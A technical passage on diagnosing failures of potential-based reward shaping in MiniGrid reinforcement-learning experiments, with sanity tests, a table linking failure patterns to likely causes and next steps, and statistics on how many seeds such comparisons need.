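In the MiniGrid tasks, where the starting potential is −1, the sum before normalisation should be exactly 1 for episodes that end at the goal or in lava. For timeouts, it should be between 0.96 and 1 if the agent ends no farther from the goal than it started. With the bonus that ignores retreat, an agent moving back and forth between two cells can collect about 2. Since the correct value is known for every episode, nobody has to choose an alarm threshold.

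Without a potential, such alarms are less reliable. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote reward functions and revised them after short trial runs. A program warned the model when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but success was below 20%. On KeyCorridor, a MiniGrid task, switching this warning off raised average success from 71% to 100%, which suggests false alarms, though each figure comes from only three runs. On the same task, lengthening the trial runs from 300 to 800 episodes raised success from 49% to 100%, again over three runs each.

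Evaluation should use the return from the original task, as in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, which scores agents by their discounted return on the sparse reward. Success rates alone don't show how long a policy takes to reach the goal.

### From the pattern to the cause

The easiest step is to rerun the return test on episodes from the failing run, with that run's wrappers and settings. A short test with random actions may have missed the states and time limits that an agent stuck in a loop reaches. If the rewards pass, the paired-learner test can start from the failing network's weights. If either test fails, the failure needs to be explained before anyone changes the potential.

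The next test keeps the shaping wrapper in place but sets Φ = 0 everywhere. With the same seeds and one processor thread, this run should match an unshaped run exactly. If it doesn't, the wrapper is changing something besides the reward, such as the number format or the handling of resets.

Once the code has passed its tests, the most informative experiment is to try a better potential. On a small map, the programmer can compute shortest paths or optimal values and use them as the potential in the same wrapper. If this potential works and the original doesn't, the original is probably at fault. A quicker check is to take pairs of states whose progress is known and count how often the potential ranks them correctly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* varied the accuracy of the comparisons used to train its potential and found that learning clearly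 improved at accuracies of 60% and above, where guessing gives about 50%.

One test for a scale problem is to multiply the processed base reward and the potentials by the same positive constant, with any normaliser off or frozen. The optimal policies stay the same, so a large change in the learning curve means the learner is sensitive to scale. Another control is an unshaped run whose rewards have the same standard deviation as the shaped run's. If it learns just as badly, the potential may not be the cause.

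| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The shaping sum is wrong for only one type of episode end | Fault in the terminal, time-limit or reset code | Find the first wrong step with the return test |
| The shaping sum is wrong for every type of end | Wrong γ, or clipping or normalisation after shaping | Compare the rewards before and after each wrapper |
| The rewards pass, but the paired learners differ | Fault in the learner's targets, updates or action choice | Compare errors first, then weights |
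| All tests pass, and a better potential works | Poor potential | Check how the original ranks pairs of states |
| All tests pass, and adding a constant to Φ changes the curve sharply | Mismatch with the starting values or step reward | Choose b as Müller and Kudenko do, and check the rewards at episode ends |
| All tests pass, and a fixed divisor or a change of scale cures the run | Scale problem | Normalise only the base reward, or use a fixed divisor |
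| Unshaped runs and runs with a good potential also fail | Problem in the learner or the task | Test whether the critic ranks actions correctly |

One run per setting is too few for any of these comparisons. If a potential makes 30% of runs fail, as the shortest-path potential did on SimpleCrossing, there is about a 17% chance that five runs will all succeed and about a 3% chance that ten will. Three failures in ten with shaping and none in ten without could also be chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 21% of the time if shaping had no effect. Likewise, the fall from three failures to two after the shift is little evidence that the shift helped. Rerunning only the seeds that failed is not enough either. Seeds 4, 5 and 8 failed with the original potential, and seeds 4 and 6 failed with the shifted one, so rerunning only 4, 5 and 8 would have missed the failure on seed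 6 and made it look as if the shift had partly fixed the problem.
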